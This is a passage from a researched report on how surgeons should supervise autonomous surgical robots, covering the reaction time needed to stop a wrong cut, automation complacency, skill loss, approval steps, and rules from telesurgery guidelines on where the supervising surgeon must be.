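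| Intervene | Where the instruments are and what they are holding | A stop control within reach; instruments or a console for continuing by hand |

The first two steps overlap with what researchers in aviation and driving call situation awareness. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) describes Mica Endsley's three levels of it: perceiving what is there, understanding it, and predicting what comes next. Prediction is especially important in surgery, because a surgeon who recognises the wrong duct only as the scissors close is too late to stop the cut.

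Failures at different steps need different remedies. For instance, a faster stop button does not help a surgeon who cannot see the tissue at risk.

### The kidney-tumour experiment

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that removes a kidney tumour together with a 6-millimetre margin of healthy tissue. The researchers tested it on gel models cast from the CT scans of four patients. One arm carries a depth camera and a needle that cuts with electric current, and the other lifts the tumour with a suction cup.

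The robot works in a loop. It scans the surface of the kidney, and software estimates where the tumour and its margin lie, including the parts out of view. The software then plans one cut and displays it. The robot makes the cut if the supervisor approves it and skips it if not, then scans again. The first cut runs around the tumour, and the later ones go underneath it in slices 3 millimetres apart.

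The robot removed eight tumours with 77 cuts, without cutting into any of them, and took 12 minutes on average. A surgeon who removed four tumours from the same models by hand also left no tumour behind, and needed less than four minutes for each. The surgeon spared more healthy tissue but came within a millimetre of the tumour every time. These results show that the method can work, but not that it is safe for patients, because the models did not bleed and the set-up imitated open surgery, which gives a robot more room than keyhole surgery does.

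Two people watched over the robot. The supervisor approved the plans and could halt the program from the computer. The assistant held the robot's control panel, which activates the arms, and controlled the power cable of the cutting tool. Together with the software, they operated four layers of interlocks:

| Interlock | Who or what operates it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Supervisor | The cutting arm does not move until the supervisor accepts the plan |
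| Speed limits | Software | At most 2 mm per second in tissue, 5 close to it and 60 elsewhere |
| Program halt | Supervisor | The arms' own controllers trigger a stop within 0.008 seconds |
| Physical controls | Assistant | Deactivating the robot leaves its arms holding still; unplugging the tool cuts its current at once |

The speed limits are the only safeguard that works without someone first noticing a problem. The supervisor and the assistant also depend on each other, because the program cannot switch off the cutting current. If the supervisor halts the arm while the needle is in tissue, the needle may stay live until the assistant switches off the current. They therefore need an agreed signal, like the spoken order for an emergency undocking.

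Kilmer and colleagues regard plan approval as the main protection against a wrong cut. The supervisor rejected 20 of 97 plans, or about one in five, and asked for a new plan when the anatomy on the screen clearly differed from the real kidney because the software had confused the kidney with its background. One operation had eight rejections and two had none. Nobody carried out the rejected plans, so the experiment cannot show how many would have hit the tumour.

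Another four operations tested a simpler version of the robot, which scanned the kidney once and then assumed that the tumour kept its shape. A supervisor watched these too, but the robot cut into the tumour in three of them. In the fourth, the supervisor stopped the program because the cutting needle had come too close to the suction cup. The supervisor could see the needle nearing the cup, but other tissue largely hid the tumour. Kilmer and colleagues do not report any attempt to prevent the punctures, so the supervisor may have let the simpler version run to measure its performance. But the same difficulty would arise in a patient, where a cut into a tumour often goes unnoticed until a laboratory examines the tissue hours or days later.

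### How long three seconds is

The time a supervisor has to react is the distance to the critical tissue divided by the speed of the tool. For the kidney robot, this is 6 millimetres divided by 2 millimetres per second, or 3 seconds. Doubling the speed or halving the distance would halve that time.

| Margin | At 0.5 mm per second | At 1 mm per second | At 2 mm per second | At 5 mm per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
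| 2 mm | 4 s | 2 s | 1 s | 0.4 s |
| 6 mm | 12 s | 6 s | 3 s | 1.2 s |
| 10 mm | 20 s | 10 s | 5 s | 2 s |

The three-second figure assumes that the needle starts at the edge of a full margin and turns straight towards the tumour. If it drifts inwards at 30 degrees to the tumour's surface, the supervisor has six seconds, although a slow drift is harder to see. The margin can also be thinner than planned. Even in the eight successful operations, its thinnest point averaged 2.2 millimetres, which the needle could cross in 1.1 seconds.

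Nobody seems to have measured how quickly surgeons stop an autonomous robot that is making a bad cut. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* notes that researchers in surgical automation rarely test the quality of the handover to a human. The best measurements of takeover time come from research on driving, where the term usually means the time from a warning to the driver's first deliberate use of the controls.

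Levendovics and colleagues measured takeover time by turning a da Vinci surgical console into a driving simulator. Fifteen people with driving licences each typed a text message, with their heads outside the console, while a simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds. Then an alarm sounded and they had to take over. In half the scenarios, a pedestrian had stepped out three seconds ahead of the car, and in the others the alarm was false. The drivers took over in 2.8 seconds on average in the runs that ended in a collision and 2.7 seconds in the rest. In 2.7 seconds, the kidney robot would cut 5.4 of its 6 millimetres.

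Larger collections of driving data give a similar average but a very wide spread. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. In one analysis of 520 takeovers, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers are far slower than average, so a time limit based on the average would be too short for many people.

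A person taking over from an automated system also needs time to regain control after first reacting. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* describes 540 driving takeovers in which drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and press a button, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. The slowest took 21 seconds to regain control after pressing the button.

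A supervising surgeon has two advantages over these drivers. The surgeon should already be watching, and at first only has to stop the robot, which takes a single action. But the drivers had an alarm, whereas the surgeon has to notice without one that the robot is cutting smoothly in the wrong place. This disadvantage probably outweighs both advantages when the surgeon can't see the tissue at risk.

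Taking manual control of a robot takes longer than stopping it. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an operator stopped a bolt-tightening industrial robot and then steered it remotely. Over 20 trials, the operator needed 3 to 10 seconds after stopping the robot to gain effective control. The operator completed the task in 19 trials, but in the other the robot collided with itself while the operator was attending to the bolt. A surgeon who takes over from a console could make the same mistake by concentrating on the instrument tip and losing track of the arms.

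### Attention and trust

The comparison so far assumes that the supervisor is paying attention. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises her argument, automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, and weakens the skills they need for it.

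Later research, much of it on aviation, supports the first half of this. People who watch a reliable machine pay it less attention (complacency) and tend to accept its output (automation bias). According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey found both effects in experts as well as novices, and training did little to prevent them. Still, *The digital scalpel*, a commentary from August 2026, points out that autopilots made flying much safer overall, even though they led to complacency among pilots.

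The clearest medical experiment comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

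A study of heart surgeons found a milder effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes how Leon and colleagues had surgeons rate five language models' answers to 15 difficult cases, then read expert answers and change their ratings if they wished. The surgeons withdrew approval in 7.57% of ratings and granted it in only 2.59%, so they had been too generous at first. Both studies concern written or on-screen advice, which a doctor can reread, whereas a surgeon supervising a moving robot has less time to reconsider.

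People also tend to make different mistakes when a machine advises them than when it acts by itself. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, as the radiologists did, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A surgeon who lets a robot continue towards the wrong duct makes an error of omission, and experiments on supervising machines suggest that these errors are common.

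In an early version of the conversation system in *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024), human operators listened to a machine talking with a person and could take over whenever the conversation broke down. Nearly half of the operators never did, even during long silences. This may be partly because interrupting a conversation is awkward. Surgeons should feel less awkward about interrupting a robot, although a junior surgeon might hesitate if a senior colleague had approved the plan.

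Experienced supervisors may also wait longer before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people watched a mobile robot navigate and stepped in when they thought it was failing. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot getting stuck near a wall. People with more experience stepped in later, closer to the point of failure, because they knew that the robot could often recover by itself. Waiting is sensible when a robot is stuck near a wall, but with the kidney robot, each extra second uses up 2 millimetres, or a third of the margin.

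### Loss of practice

A surgeon who takes over from the robot must be able to finish the operation by hand. If a surgeon supervises 200 operations a year and has to take over in one of every 100, they get about two chances a year to practise on a patient. If the robot improves to one takeover in 1,000, they get about one chance every five years, probably in a harder case than before.

*The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (2024), a review of the ethics literature, lists a gradual decline in surgeons' manual skills as a possible consequence of greater robot autonomy, a claim based on argument rather than measurement. The closest measurements come from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps on the screen while the doctor steers the camera.

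Studies conflict on whether doctors who have become used to artificial intelligence software find fewer polyps without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors found a precancerous polyp in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the software was introduced, but in only 22.4% of those they later did without it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such decline among 13 Norwegian doctors, whom they followed through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of the software. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before using it and 27.2% after giving it up. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they ended up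 about where they had started.

The Norwegian study is reassuring but not conclusive. Within its margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Both studies measured how well doctors spot polyps while steering the camera themselves. A surgeon who supervises an autonomous robot gives up the manual work as well, so the loss of skill could be greater. To be safe, hospitals should assume that manual skill fades without use and have supervising surgeons do some operations by hand.

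### Approval before each step

People who favour supervision reply that the robot can pause for approval before each cut. With the kidney robot, the surgeon would then check a drawing of the next cut instead of having to stop a moving needle within three seconds. Pausing also limits the damage from outdated information, because the robot scans again before it plans another cut.

Approving a robot's actions takes time. The kidney robot needed approval for about ten cuts per tumour, and its operations took longer because it repeatedly changed position between scanning and cutting. In a real operation of this kind, surgeons commonly clamp the kidney's blood supply, so every pause lengthens the time the kidney goes without blood. If hospitals want shorter operations, approval steps are an obvious thing to remove. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes the same pressure in computer security, where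 software can repair a flaw in seconds and a human approval step becomes a bottleneck.

Surgeons may also approve plans without properly checking them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on AI agents in general, warns that people can keep approving an agent's actions while checking the details only superficially. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a June 2026 white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that surgeons may passively accept a wrong recommendation. The kidney supervisor had reason to stay alert because about one plan in five was unacceptable. With a better robot, a surgeon might approve hundreds of good plans before a bad one appeared, and the radiology experiment shows how badly people can perform after only ten good suggestions.

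The surgeon could mark the intended cut before seeing the robot's plan, so that the software could flag any difference between them. This would take longer than pressing a button, so it makes most sense for cuts that a surgeon cannot undo, such as dividing a duct or artery.

Another weakness is that the supervisor sees the kidney partly through the robot's own software, so if the software misplaces a hidden tumour, the plan on the screen will still look correct. The software's estimate of the tumour's centre was off by 2.1 millimetres on average, and by 13.2 millimetres when the researchers left out a step that cleans up the edges of the picture. Kilmer and colleagues suggest adding ultrasound or fluorescence imaging and alerting the surgeon when it doesn't match the software's estimate. This independent check would probably help more than giving the surgeon longer to study the software's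 picture.

Software interlocks can enforce some checks without relying on anyone's attention. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a knee-replacement robot whose software cannot issue a cutting command until it has a valid alignment with the bone. The interlock takes none of the surgeon's time, but it guarantees only that the steps happen in the right order. The robot's success rate was 86% in seven trials on an artificial knee, so a cut could still go wrong after the software had permitted it.

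### Slower movement and requests for help

Slowing the robot near critical tissue is the most direct way to give the surgeon more time to take over. Studies of driving recommend giving people 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues reviewed driving studies and used those with usable figures to calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds plus a 6-second buffer, or 8.65 seconds in total. To give a surgeon that long with a 6-millimetre margin, the kidney robot would have to cut at about 0.7 millimetres per second, roughly a third of its present speed. At its present speed, it would need a 17-millimetre margin, which would sacrifice far too much healthy kidney.

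A surgeon probably needs less time than this, because part of the buffer is for steering the car out of danger. The same review found that overly long warnings make takeovers worse, partly because drivers dismiss them as false alarms. A robot that moves slowly throughout the operation might tire its supervisor in a similar way, so it would be better for the robot to slow down only where a mistake would be serious.

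*RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that fetches and hands over supplies in simulated operations. The robot slows as it approaches a protected zone around the surgeon and stops at the boundary. The same principle could protect an artery, but only if the robot can locate the artery accurately. A blood vessel that moves and lies under fat is harder to locate than the zone around a surgeon. If the robot's map is off by 2 millimetres, the robot may slow down 2 millimetres too late. At 2 millimetres per second, that gives the surgeon one second less to intervene.

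A robot could also signal when it needs human help. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) contrasts two ways of deciding when a human should take over. In one, the human decides, and so has to watch continuously and predict what the robot will do. In the other, software estimates its own uncertainty and hands over control when this gets too high. The paper reports tests of the second approach on a research version of the da Vinci that handles soft tissue, with people taking over. The developers of the conversation system made a similar change by adding a message that told operators when to step in.

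A request for help comes too late if the robot keeps cutting while it waits. A surgeon who needs 2.7 seconds to respond would again have 0.6 millimetres left. The robot should therefore stop before asking for help. It should also stay stopped until someone deliberately restarts it, so that it cannot start moving again while the surgeon's hands are near the instruments. Jia and colleagues' humanoid stays stopped in this way after an emergency stop.

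Requests for help do not catch mistakes that the software makes with high confidence, such as identifying the wrong duct. Too many requests also cause problems. In the driving experiment on the da Vinci console, collisions were most frequent when the alarm was false but another car was approaching, because the drivers were safe until they reacted. Surgeons may also start to dismiss requests if many are needless. Requests for help are therefore a useful addition to approval steps but a poor replacement for them.

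### Practice in takeover

Simulators let surgeons practise emergencies that they would rarely meet in patients. Evidence from the da Vinci console suggests that practice does not make people faster, as drivers' takeover times did not improve significantly over four scenarios. Their awareness of the situation rose a little, and they had fewer collisions in the last two scenarios than in the second. In those last two, drivers who understood the situation better also had fewer collisions, but reaction time made no clear difference. This is weak evidence, from 15 people with four short runs each, but it suggests that training should concentrate on recognising what is going wrong.

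Such training might help surgeons notice an error earlier, when the needle has just begun to drift, and it could maintain the manual skills they need after the robot stops. Three seconds would still be very little time, however much they trained. Since complacency affects trained people too, the simulated robot should work well for long stretches and then fail without an alarm. If surgeons were told in advance that an emergency was coming, the exercise would test their reactions but not whether they were paying attention.

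*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, from August 2026, sensibly proposes testing whether trainees who learn with AI guidance still perform well after it is taken away. The equivalent test for a supervising surgeon would be to stop the robot halfway through a simulated operation, with only some clips placed, and see whether the surgeon can say what has been done and finish by hand.

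## Must the surgeon be in the room, in the building or only connected?

The closest we have to a tested answer comes from telesurgery. In *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery*, the report of a 2025 consensus conference, Fong, Raptis and colleagues say that a surgeon who can operate by hand should be in the operating room during the critical parts of a high-risk operation, and on site during any other operation. No comparable rule seems to exist for robots that act by themselves.

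A supervising surgeon has to watch the robot and rescue the patient if something goes wrong. With a good view and a stop control, a surgeon could in principle watch from another city, but a rescue requires hands-on work that only someone nearby can do.

### The case for each answer

Bleeding is the best reason to keep the surgeon in the room. A trained team can undock a robot in about half a minute, but then someone has to find the torn vessel and close it. If an artery loses 200 millilitres of blood a minute, the patient will have lost a litre, about a fifth of an adult's blood, by the time a surgeon five minutes away arrives. A surgeon in the room could be at the table within a minute or two.

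A surgeon in the room can also hand over control more easily. According to *The robotic PIANO*, control may have to pass immediately to the people at the table when blood hides the view or the robot fails, and a console surgeon who holds on to it can delay the rescue. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it applies even more strongly to a surgeon in another city, who cannot see the room directly.

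The main argument for letting the surgeon work elsewhere in the building is that emergencies are rare. In the large studies that Fong and colleagues tabulate, surgeons converted between 0.8% and 1.9% of robotic gallbladder removals. At a rate of 1%, a surgeon who only stood by during two-hour operations would wait an average of 200 hours for each conversion. That surgeon could see patients in a clinic down the corridor and still arrive within minutes. But a surgeon halfway through another operation cannot come, even from the next room.

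The argument for a remote surgeon is access to care. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* that China's best hospitals are concentrated in the larger cities, so patients from elsewhere face long journeys and long waits. Distance matters even more in a stroke, because brain tissue dies by the minute. Kelly (2026) reports in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* that manufacturers are preparing for surgeons to treat patients hundreds of miles away. If the robots are autonomous, one supervisor could perhaps watch several at once, which would help with the shortage of surgeons.

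How much a surgeon can do from each place depends on the problem:

| Problem | Time to act | Surgeon in the room | Surgeon in the building, doing other work | Surgeon connected from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot starts a wrong cut | About 3 seconds with the kidney robot | Can stop it if watching | Cannot help in time | Can stop it if watching and the network works |
| An artery tears | Minutes at most | Can close it | Can close it if someone slows the bleeding first | Can advise, or use the robot if it still works |
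| The robot stops and will not restart | Often many minutes | Can finish by hand | Can finish by hand | Can only advise |
| The robot waits for approval | As long as the patient can safely wait | Can check the plan | Can check it on a screen | Can check it on a screen |

### The rules for telesurgery

The Clinical Robotic Surgery Association, a professional society, held its one-day conference in California in November 2025. Beforehand, five panels of surgeons and other specialists had reviewed 229 articles and drafted 21 statements. Participants voted yes or no anonymously, and a statement needed 80% to pass. The society followed the "Danish model", in which a jury without expertise in the subject then reviews the results. The ten jurors included a patient advocate, a nursing administrator and a robotics engineer, but six were surgeons. The jury approved all 21 statements unanimously.

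The statement on the surgeon's presence passed with 92% of the expert vote. It requires a local surgeon, formally approved by the hospital, who can either perform the procedure or control bleeding. Related statements cover instruments and blood, and all of them depend on the risk of the operation:

| Requirement | High risk | Moderate or low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Local surgeon | In the operating room during the critical parts | On site and available throughout |
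| Instruments for open surgery | A set for that operation, immediately available | Suitable instruments in the operating suite |
| Blood | Matched to the patient and confirmed as available | According to the hospital's own rules |

An operation counts as high risk if the chance of major bleeding requiring transfusion is above 1.5%. The patient's general health and the state of the back-up power and network also matter. The experts agreed (94%) that the whole local team and the remote surgeons should practise emergency undocking, conversion for bleeding and handling a lost connection before a programme starts. They also agreed (97%) that both sites must share an emergency plan.

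Fong and colleagues grade the evidence for the rule on the surgeon's presence as "low", meaning the true effect could be substantially different from what the studies suggest. They still make it a "strong" recommendation, as they do with all 21. This is defensible, because the rule mostly takes up surgeons' time, whereas without it a patient could bleed to death with nobody present who can operate. But the rule is based on expert judgement, and nobody seems to have compared patients whose local surgeon stood in the room with patients whose surgeon was down the corridor.

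The process also had flaws. The final list includes two statements, on shared liability and on how hospitals should judge their readiness, that received only 76% and 78% of the expert vote, below the conference's threshold. Many of the authors have ties to industry, and several work for companies that make surgical robots or sell telesurgery services. These companies would gain from telesurgery without a local surgeon, so their support for requiring one makes the rule more credible, if anything.

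Japan's rules are stricter. Mori, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition*, written for the Japan Surgical Society, distinguish three types of telesurgery:

- In telementoring, a remote surgeon guides the local one by voice and by drawing on the screen, but does not touch the controls.
- In telesurgical support, both surgeons can steer the robot and pass control back and forth. The local surgeon has the main responsibility, and the local team must be able to finish without help.
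- In full telesurgery, the patient's hospital has no surgeon on site. This is technically feasible, but Japan has not approved it because of concerns about safety and ethics.

The local surgeon or staff must take the lead in deciding whether to stop the remote part of an operation, which is sensible because they can see the whole patient and will have to deal with the consequences. The hospital also needs the staff and equipment to finish by keyhole or open surgery, and both sites need clinical engineers. The local surgeon must be board-certified, have the right robot training, and have performed the planned operation or received direct instruction in it at least once, unless the relevant specialist society sets a higher standard. This minimum is low, given that a surgeon instructed in the operation only once might have to finish it alone in an emergency.

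A 2022 resolution by Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine requires a surgeon and an assistant surgeon to be with the patient during telesurgery in case the robot malfunctions or the connection fails, according to Trindade, Teixeira and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical and legal aspects concerning robotic surgery in Brazil*. They mention no exception for low-risk operations.

All three sets of rules therefore call for a surgeon at the patient's hospital, except in one type of telesurgery, which Japan does not allow. They differ more on what that surgeon must be able to do. The conference would accept someone who can stop the bleeding but not complete the operation, while the Japanese guidelines call for a team that can complete it. The Japanese standard is better for autonomous robots, because if a robot breaks down partway through, someone has to finish the operation even if the patient isn't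 bleeding.

These rules also limit how much telesurgery can ease the shortage of surgeons, because each operation now occupies two of them. Telesurgery can still give patients access to specialists, but only at hospitals that have a surgeon of their own. For example, a small hospital whose general surgeon can control bleeding but rarely removes a prostate could offer the operation with a distant specialist at the controls.

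### The trial of remote against local surgery

Wang and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of telesurgery, at five Chinese hospitals between December 2023 and June 2024. They assigned 72 patients with prostate cancer or a kidney tumour to a remote or a local surgeon, both using the same type of robot. Nine patients withdrew, leaving 32 remote operations and 31 local ones. Each surgeon had completed more than 500 robotic operations, and the remote surgeons worked 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres from their patients.

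All 32 remote operations succeeded. Success meant no major injury, no switch to another method and no postponement because of the equipment. In the local group, 30 of 31 operations succeeded. The one failure happened before the patient was anaesthetised, when equipment crushed a cable and the team postponed the operation by three days. Blood loss, complications and early recovery were similar in both groups.

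The trial shows that a remote surgeon can perform these operations well, but not that the patient's hospital can do without a surgeon on site. In every remote operation, a local surgeon was ready to take control from a back-up console in the patient's operating room if the remote system failed. None had to, but with only 32 operations, the true takeover rate could be as high as about one in 11. The trial also excluded patients with severe heart disease or a body mass index above 30, who would be more likely to need a rescue.

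Earlier telesurgery shows why a local surgeon may be necessary even when the technology works. Fong and colleagues list 21 studies of remote operations on people and record conversions in only one, a 2003 series between Baltimore and Rome. One patient developed a severe heart rhythm disturbance, and another had scar tissue that made it impossible to free the kidney. A faster network would not have prevented either problem, because neither was related to the distance.

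### The rule applied to autonomous operations

*Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* (İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay, 2026) describes a robot, so far only a concept, that would remove polyps (small growths) from the lining of the womb. It would enter through the cervix, find its way using earlier scans and a small camera, and wait for a doctor's approval before cutting.

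In a healthy patient, this would probably count as a low-risk operation, so the rule would allow the gynaecologist to be elsewhere in the building. But somebody has to watch the robot and approve the cut. In telesurgery, the local surgeon can do other work because a second surgeon controls the robot. With an autonomous robot, the gynaecologist could do so only if another doctor were supervising, perhaps over a network. A hospital that let its only gynaecologist see other patients during the operation would technically comply with the rule but leave the robot unsupervised.

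A future robot that cuts through the liver to remove a tumour would be a high-risk example. In the studies that Fong and colleagues tabulate, 10% to 18% of patients needed a transfusion after robotic liver surgery, far above the 1.5% limit. A surgeon would therefore have to be in the room during the critical parts, with matched blood and instruments for open surgery ready.

The rule leaves open which parts are critical. When a human is steering, the team can agree that the local surgeon will come in before the console surgeon divides a large vein. A robot that chooses its own next step might reach the vein sooner than anyone expected, so it would have to stop at a set distance from the vein and wait until the local surgeon confirmed being in the room. For the first such operations, it would be simpler and safer for the local surgeon to stay in the room throughout.

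Gallbladder removal, the operation closest to autonomy in the laboratory, is hard to classify. Fong and colleagues present it as low risk, but their own table gives a transfusion rate of 2.0%, from a database of 233,945 robotic operations, which makes it high risk by their definition. Hospitals would keep the surgeon down the corridor if they followed the text, but in the room if they followed the table. Having the surgeon in the room is better when the robot is autonomous, because the robot could cut the main bile duct. That would be the worst mistake, even though it might cause little bleeding.

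### Where the comparison with telesurgery fails

The comparison holds for emergencies that must be handled in person, so the telesurgery rules apply to them almost unchanged. A torn artery bleeds equally fast whether a person or software was moving the scissors, and a surgeon in another city cannot operate with a robot that has lost power.

Risk classes based on bleeding carry over poorly to autonomous robots because they do not measure mistakes in judgement, such as how often the software picks the wrong duct. In remote surgery, the surgeon at the console decides on every cut, so the local surgeon is there mainly to handle bleeding and breakdowns. When software decides, the supervisor is the main check on whether the cut is right. Hospitals would need a second scale for autonomous robots, based on how often the robot errs at a given step and whether a surgeon can repair the damage.

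If the network fails while a surgeon is steering remotely, a well-designed robot stays still because no new commands arrive. An autonomous robot can carry on without commands, and a remote supervisor could no longer see or stop it. It therefore needs an interlock that stops it whenever it has received no signal from the supervisor's console for a fraction of a second. This interlock would not detect a surgeon who had stopped watching while the connection still worked.

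When the network works, distance adds little danger. Fong and colleagues want the total delay between the surgeon's movement and the picture of its effect to stay below 300 milliseconds. In that time, the kidney robot's needle would travel 0.6 millimetres. People need an average of 2.7 seconds to take over a self-driving car, about nine times as long. So the supervisor's attention matters far more than their presence in the building, at least for stopping a bad cut.

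### One surgeon and several robots

Nobody seems to have tested how many surgical robots one surgeon can safely supervise. The rule from the 2025 conference does not specify whether a surgeon who is "available" for one operation may also be available for others.

The kidney robot gives a rough idea of the workload. It produced 97 plans in eight operations that averaged 12 minutes, or about one a minute. If a surgeon took ten seconds to check each plan, checking would take up a sixth of the surgeon's time with one robot and half with three. During each check, the other two robots might be cutting unobserved, and a bad cut could cross the safety margin in three seconds. Software could reduce this risk by letting only one robot cut at a time while the others scanned or moved into position. But the operations would take longer, and the surgeon would still have to remember three patients' anatomy.

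An emergency in one operation can also leave others unsupervised. Suppose a surgeon supervises three operations at once, and each has a 1% chance of requiring the surgeon at the table. If the risks are independent, the surgeon would have to leave the screens in about 30 of every 1,000 sessions. Two patients would need rescuing in the same session only about once in 3,400 sessions, but a single emergency is enough to leave the other two robots without a supervisor. In some operations those robots could stop and wait, but not for long while the blood supply to a kidney is clamped.

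A second surgeon on site would solve this by going to the table or taking over the screens. Three operating rooms would then need two surgeons instead of three. That saving is much smaller than if one surgeon could watch a whole row of robots, and it depends on robots that need less help than the kidney robot did.

### Who should be at the bedside

The further away the surgeon is, the more the patient depends on the bedside assistant. In an emergency undocking, the assistant becomes the de facto leader until the console surgeon can step in, according to *Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery in the Era of Robotics*. If the console surgeon were remote, the assistant would have to lead until a local surgeon arrived.

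Hospitals disagree on whether the bedside assistant should be a doctor. *Bedside assistant models in robotic abdominal and pelvic surgery* (Gosavi, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found only three studies that compared doctors with other trained staff, such as specialist nurses and physician assistants, who can treat patients under a doctor's supervision. All three studies were from the United States, and none was randomised.

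The results mildly favour assistants who are not doctors. In 90 operations on the rectum, the median time was 213 minutes with a dedicated physician assistant and 255 minutes without. In a study of 1,600 gynaecological operations, those with an assistant employed for the job took about 19 minutes less at the console and involved slightly less blood loss, after adjustment for case difficulty. In the third study, conversions in planned operations fell from 9.5% to 3.8% after a transplant and liver surgery programme introduced a dedicated team, but other things may have improved over the same period.

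The likely explanation is practice, since a physician assistant may do the job every day, while a junior doctor does it for a few months and moves on. Gosavi and colleagues warn against concluding that the two are equally safe, because the studies were too small to detect rare complications. The transplant programme had no emergency conversions before or after the change, so it offers no evidence on who handles them best.

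Surgeons who work with these assistants want them to have considerable surgical skill. In *Is high-quality robotic surgery a solo performance by the console surgeon?*, Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe the assistant's job in stomach cancer surgery. The assistant has to clear blood quickly enough for the surgeon to find its source, place clips on vessels without catching nearby tissue, and often staple the bowel. The assistant usually does this with straight instruments and a flat screen, while the console surgeon has jointed instruments and a magnified three-dimensional view. This is an opinion piece, but it makes a convincing case that basic keyhole experience is not enough.

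Training has not kept up with practice. In a survey of trainee chest surgeons, *Robotic thoracic surgery training in the UK and Republic of Ireland*, 72% said senior trainees often filled the role, but only 40 of 58 had received formal training for it. Simulation may help. *The robotic PIANO* cites a study in which 30 staff felt better prepared or performed better after practising emergency undocking together, but the study did not measure whether patients benefited.

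All this evidence comes from steered robots. An autonomous robot might do its own clipping and suction, which would make the assistant's routine work easier, but it could not open the abdomen and press on a bleeding vessel. If a surgeon is in the room, an experienced assistant from any of these professions is probably adequate. If the surgeon is elsewhere in the building, someone at the table should be able to open the abdomen and pack it, and the hospital would have to check that local law allows this. Moving the surgeon out of the room may therefore require a more highly trained assistant, which would reduce the saving.

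### What patients and clinicians want

For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, researchers at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery. All 50 expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot was doing the operating. This included the 56% who were quite or extremely willing to have an operation in which a robot did some of the work by itself.

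Their willingness depended on what the robot would control. It was 43% if the robot controlled the instruments (46% in the abstract), but only 14% if it made decisions that could leave the patient disabled. People were also more open to a robot for a routine operation, such as removing an appendix, than for brain surgery. This fits the idea of stricter rules for riskier operations, although the patients were thinking of lasting harm in general, not only bleeding.

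The study was small, and its questions were hypothetical. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and the interviewers began by describing possible benefits of the robots, which may have made participants more willing to accept them. Patients who want the surgeon in the room might also still accept an operation without one. One woman, who had travelled four hours for her surgery, liked the idea that a robot might one day allow a small hospital near her home to offer the same care. She also said she would feel less comfortable if a robot did the whole operation than if a person were connected to it. Without a remote surgeon, patients like her may have to travel a long way or go without the operation.

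The Chinese trial offers some evidence of what patients do when they face a real choice. Nine of the 72 patients withdrew, and most of them chose a da Vinci operation instead. Wang and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to a lack of confidence in Chinese-made robots and in telesurgery. Five of the nine had been assigned to a local surgeon, so distance cannot have been the only concern.

Clinicians also favour close supervision, but the evidence is weak. İnam and colleagues interviewed three gynaecologists, two anaesthetists, two nurses and three engineers about the polyp-removing robot. Participants often insisted that a doctor should supervise it continuously, and one gynaecologist said it should never make a critical decision without a doctor's approval. But the design they saw before the interviews already included continuous supervision and approval before any irreversible step, so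 their answers partly repeated what they had just read. The robot did not exist, so participants could not report how well such supervision works.

One of the nurses said that staff would still need to be present to reassure anxious patients. A nurse could do much of this, and a surgeon could do some of it by meeting the patient before the operation. The patient's wish for a familiar surgeon is therefore a weaker reason than the risk of bleeding for keeping that surgeon in the room, but it is a strong reason to be honest about the arrangement. In the Vanderbilt interviews, 98% of interviewees wanted to know how the robot would be used and 74% wanted to know how the surgeon would deal with a failure. The 2025 conference requires the consent process for telesurgery to cover the set-up, each person's role and the emergency plan. For an autonomous operation, it should also cover where the supervising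 surgeon will be, whether that surgeon will be watching other patients at the same time, and who will operate if the robot stops.

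## Should an engineer or a company representative be present?

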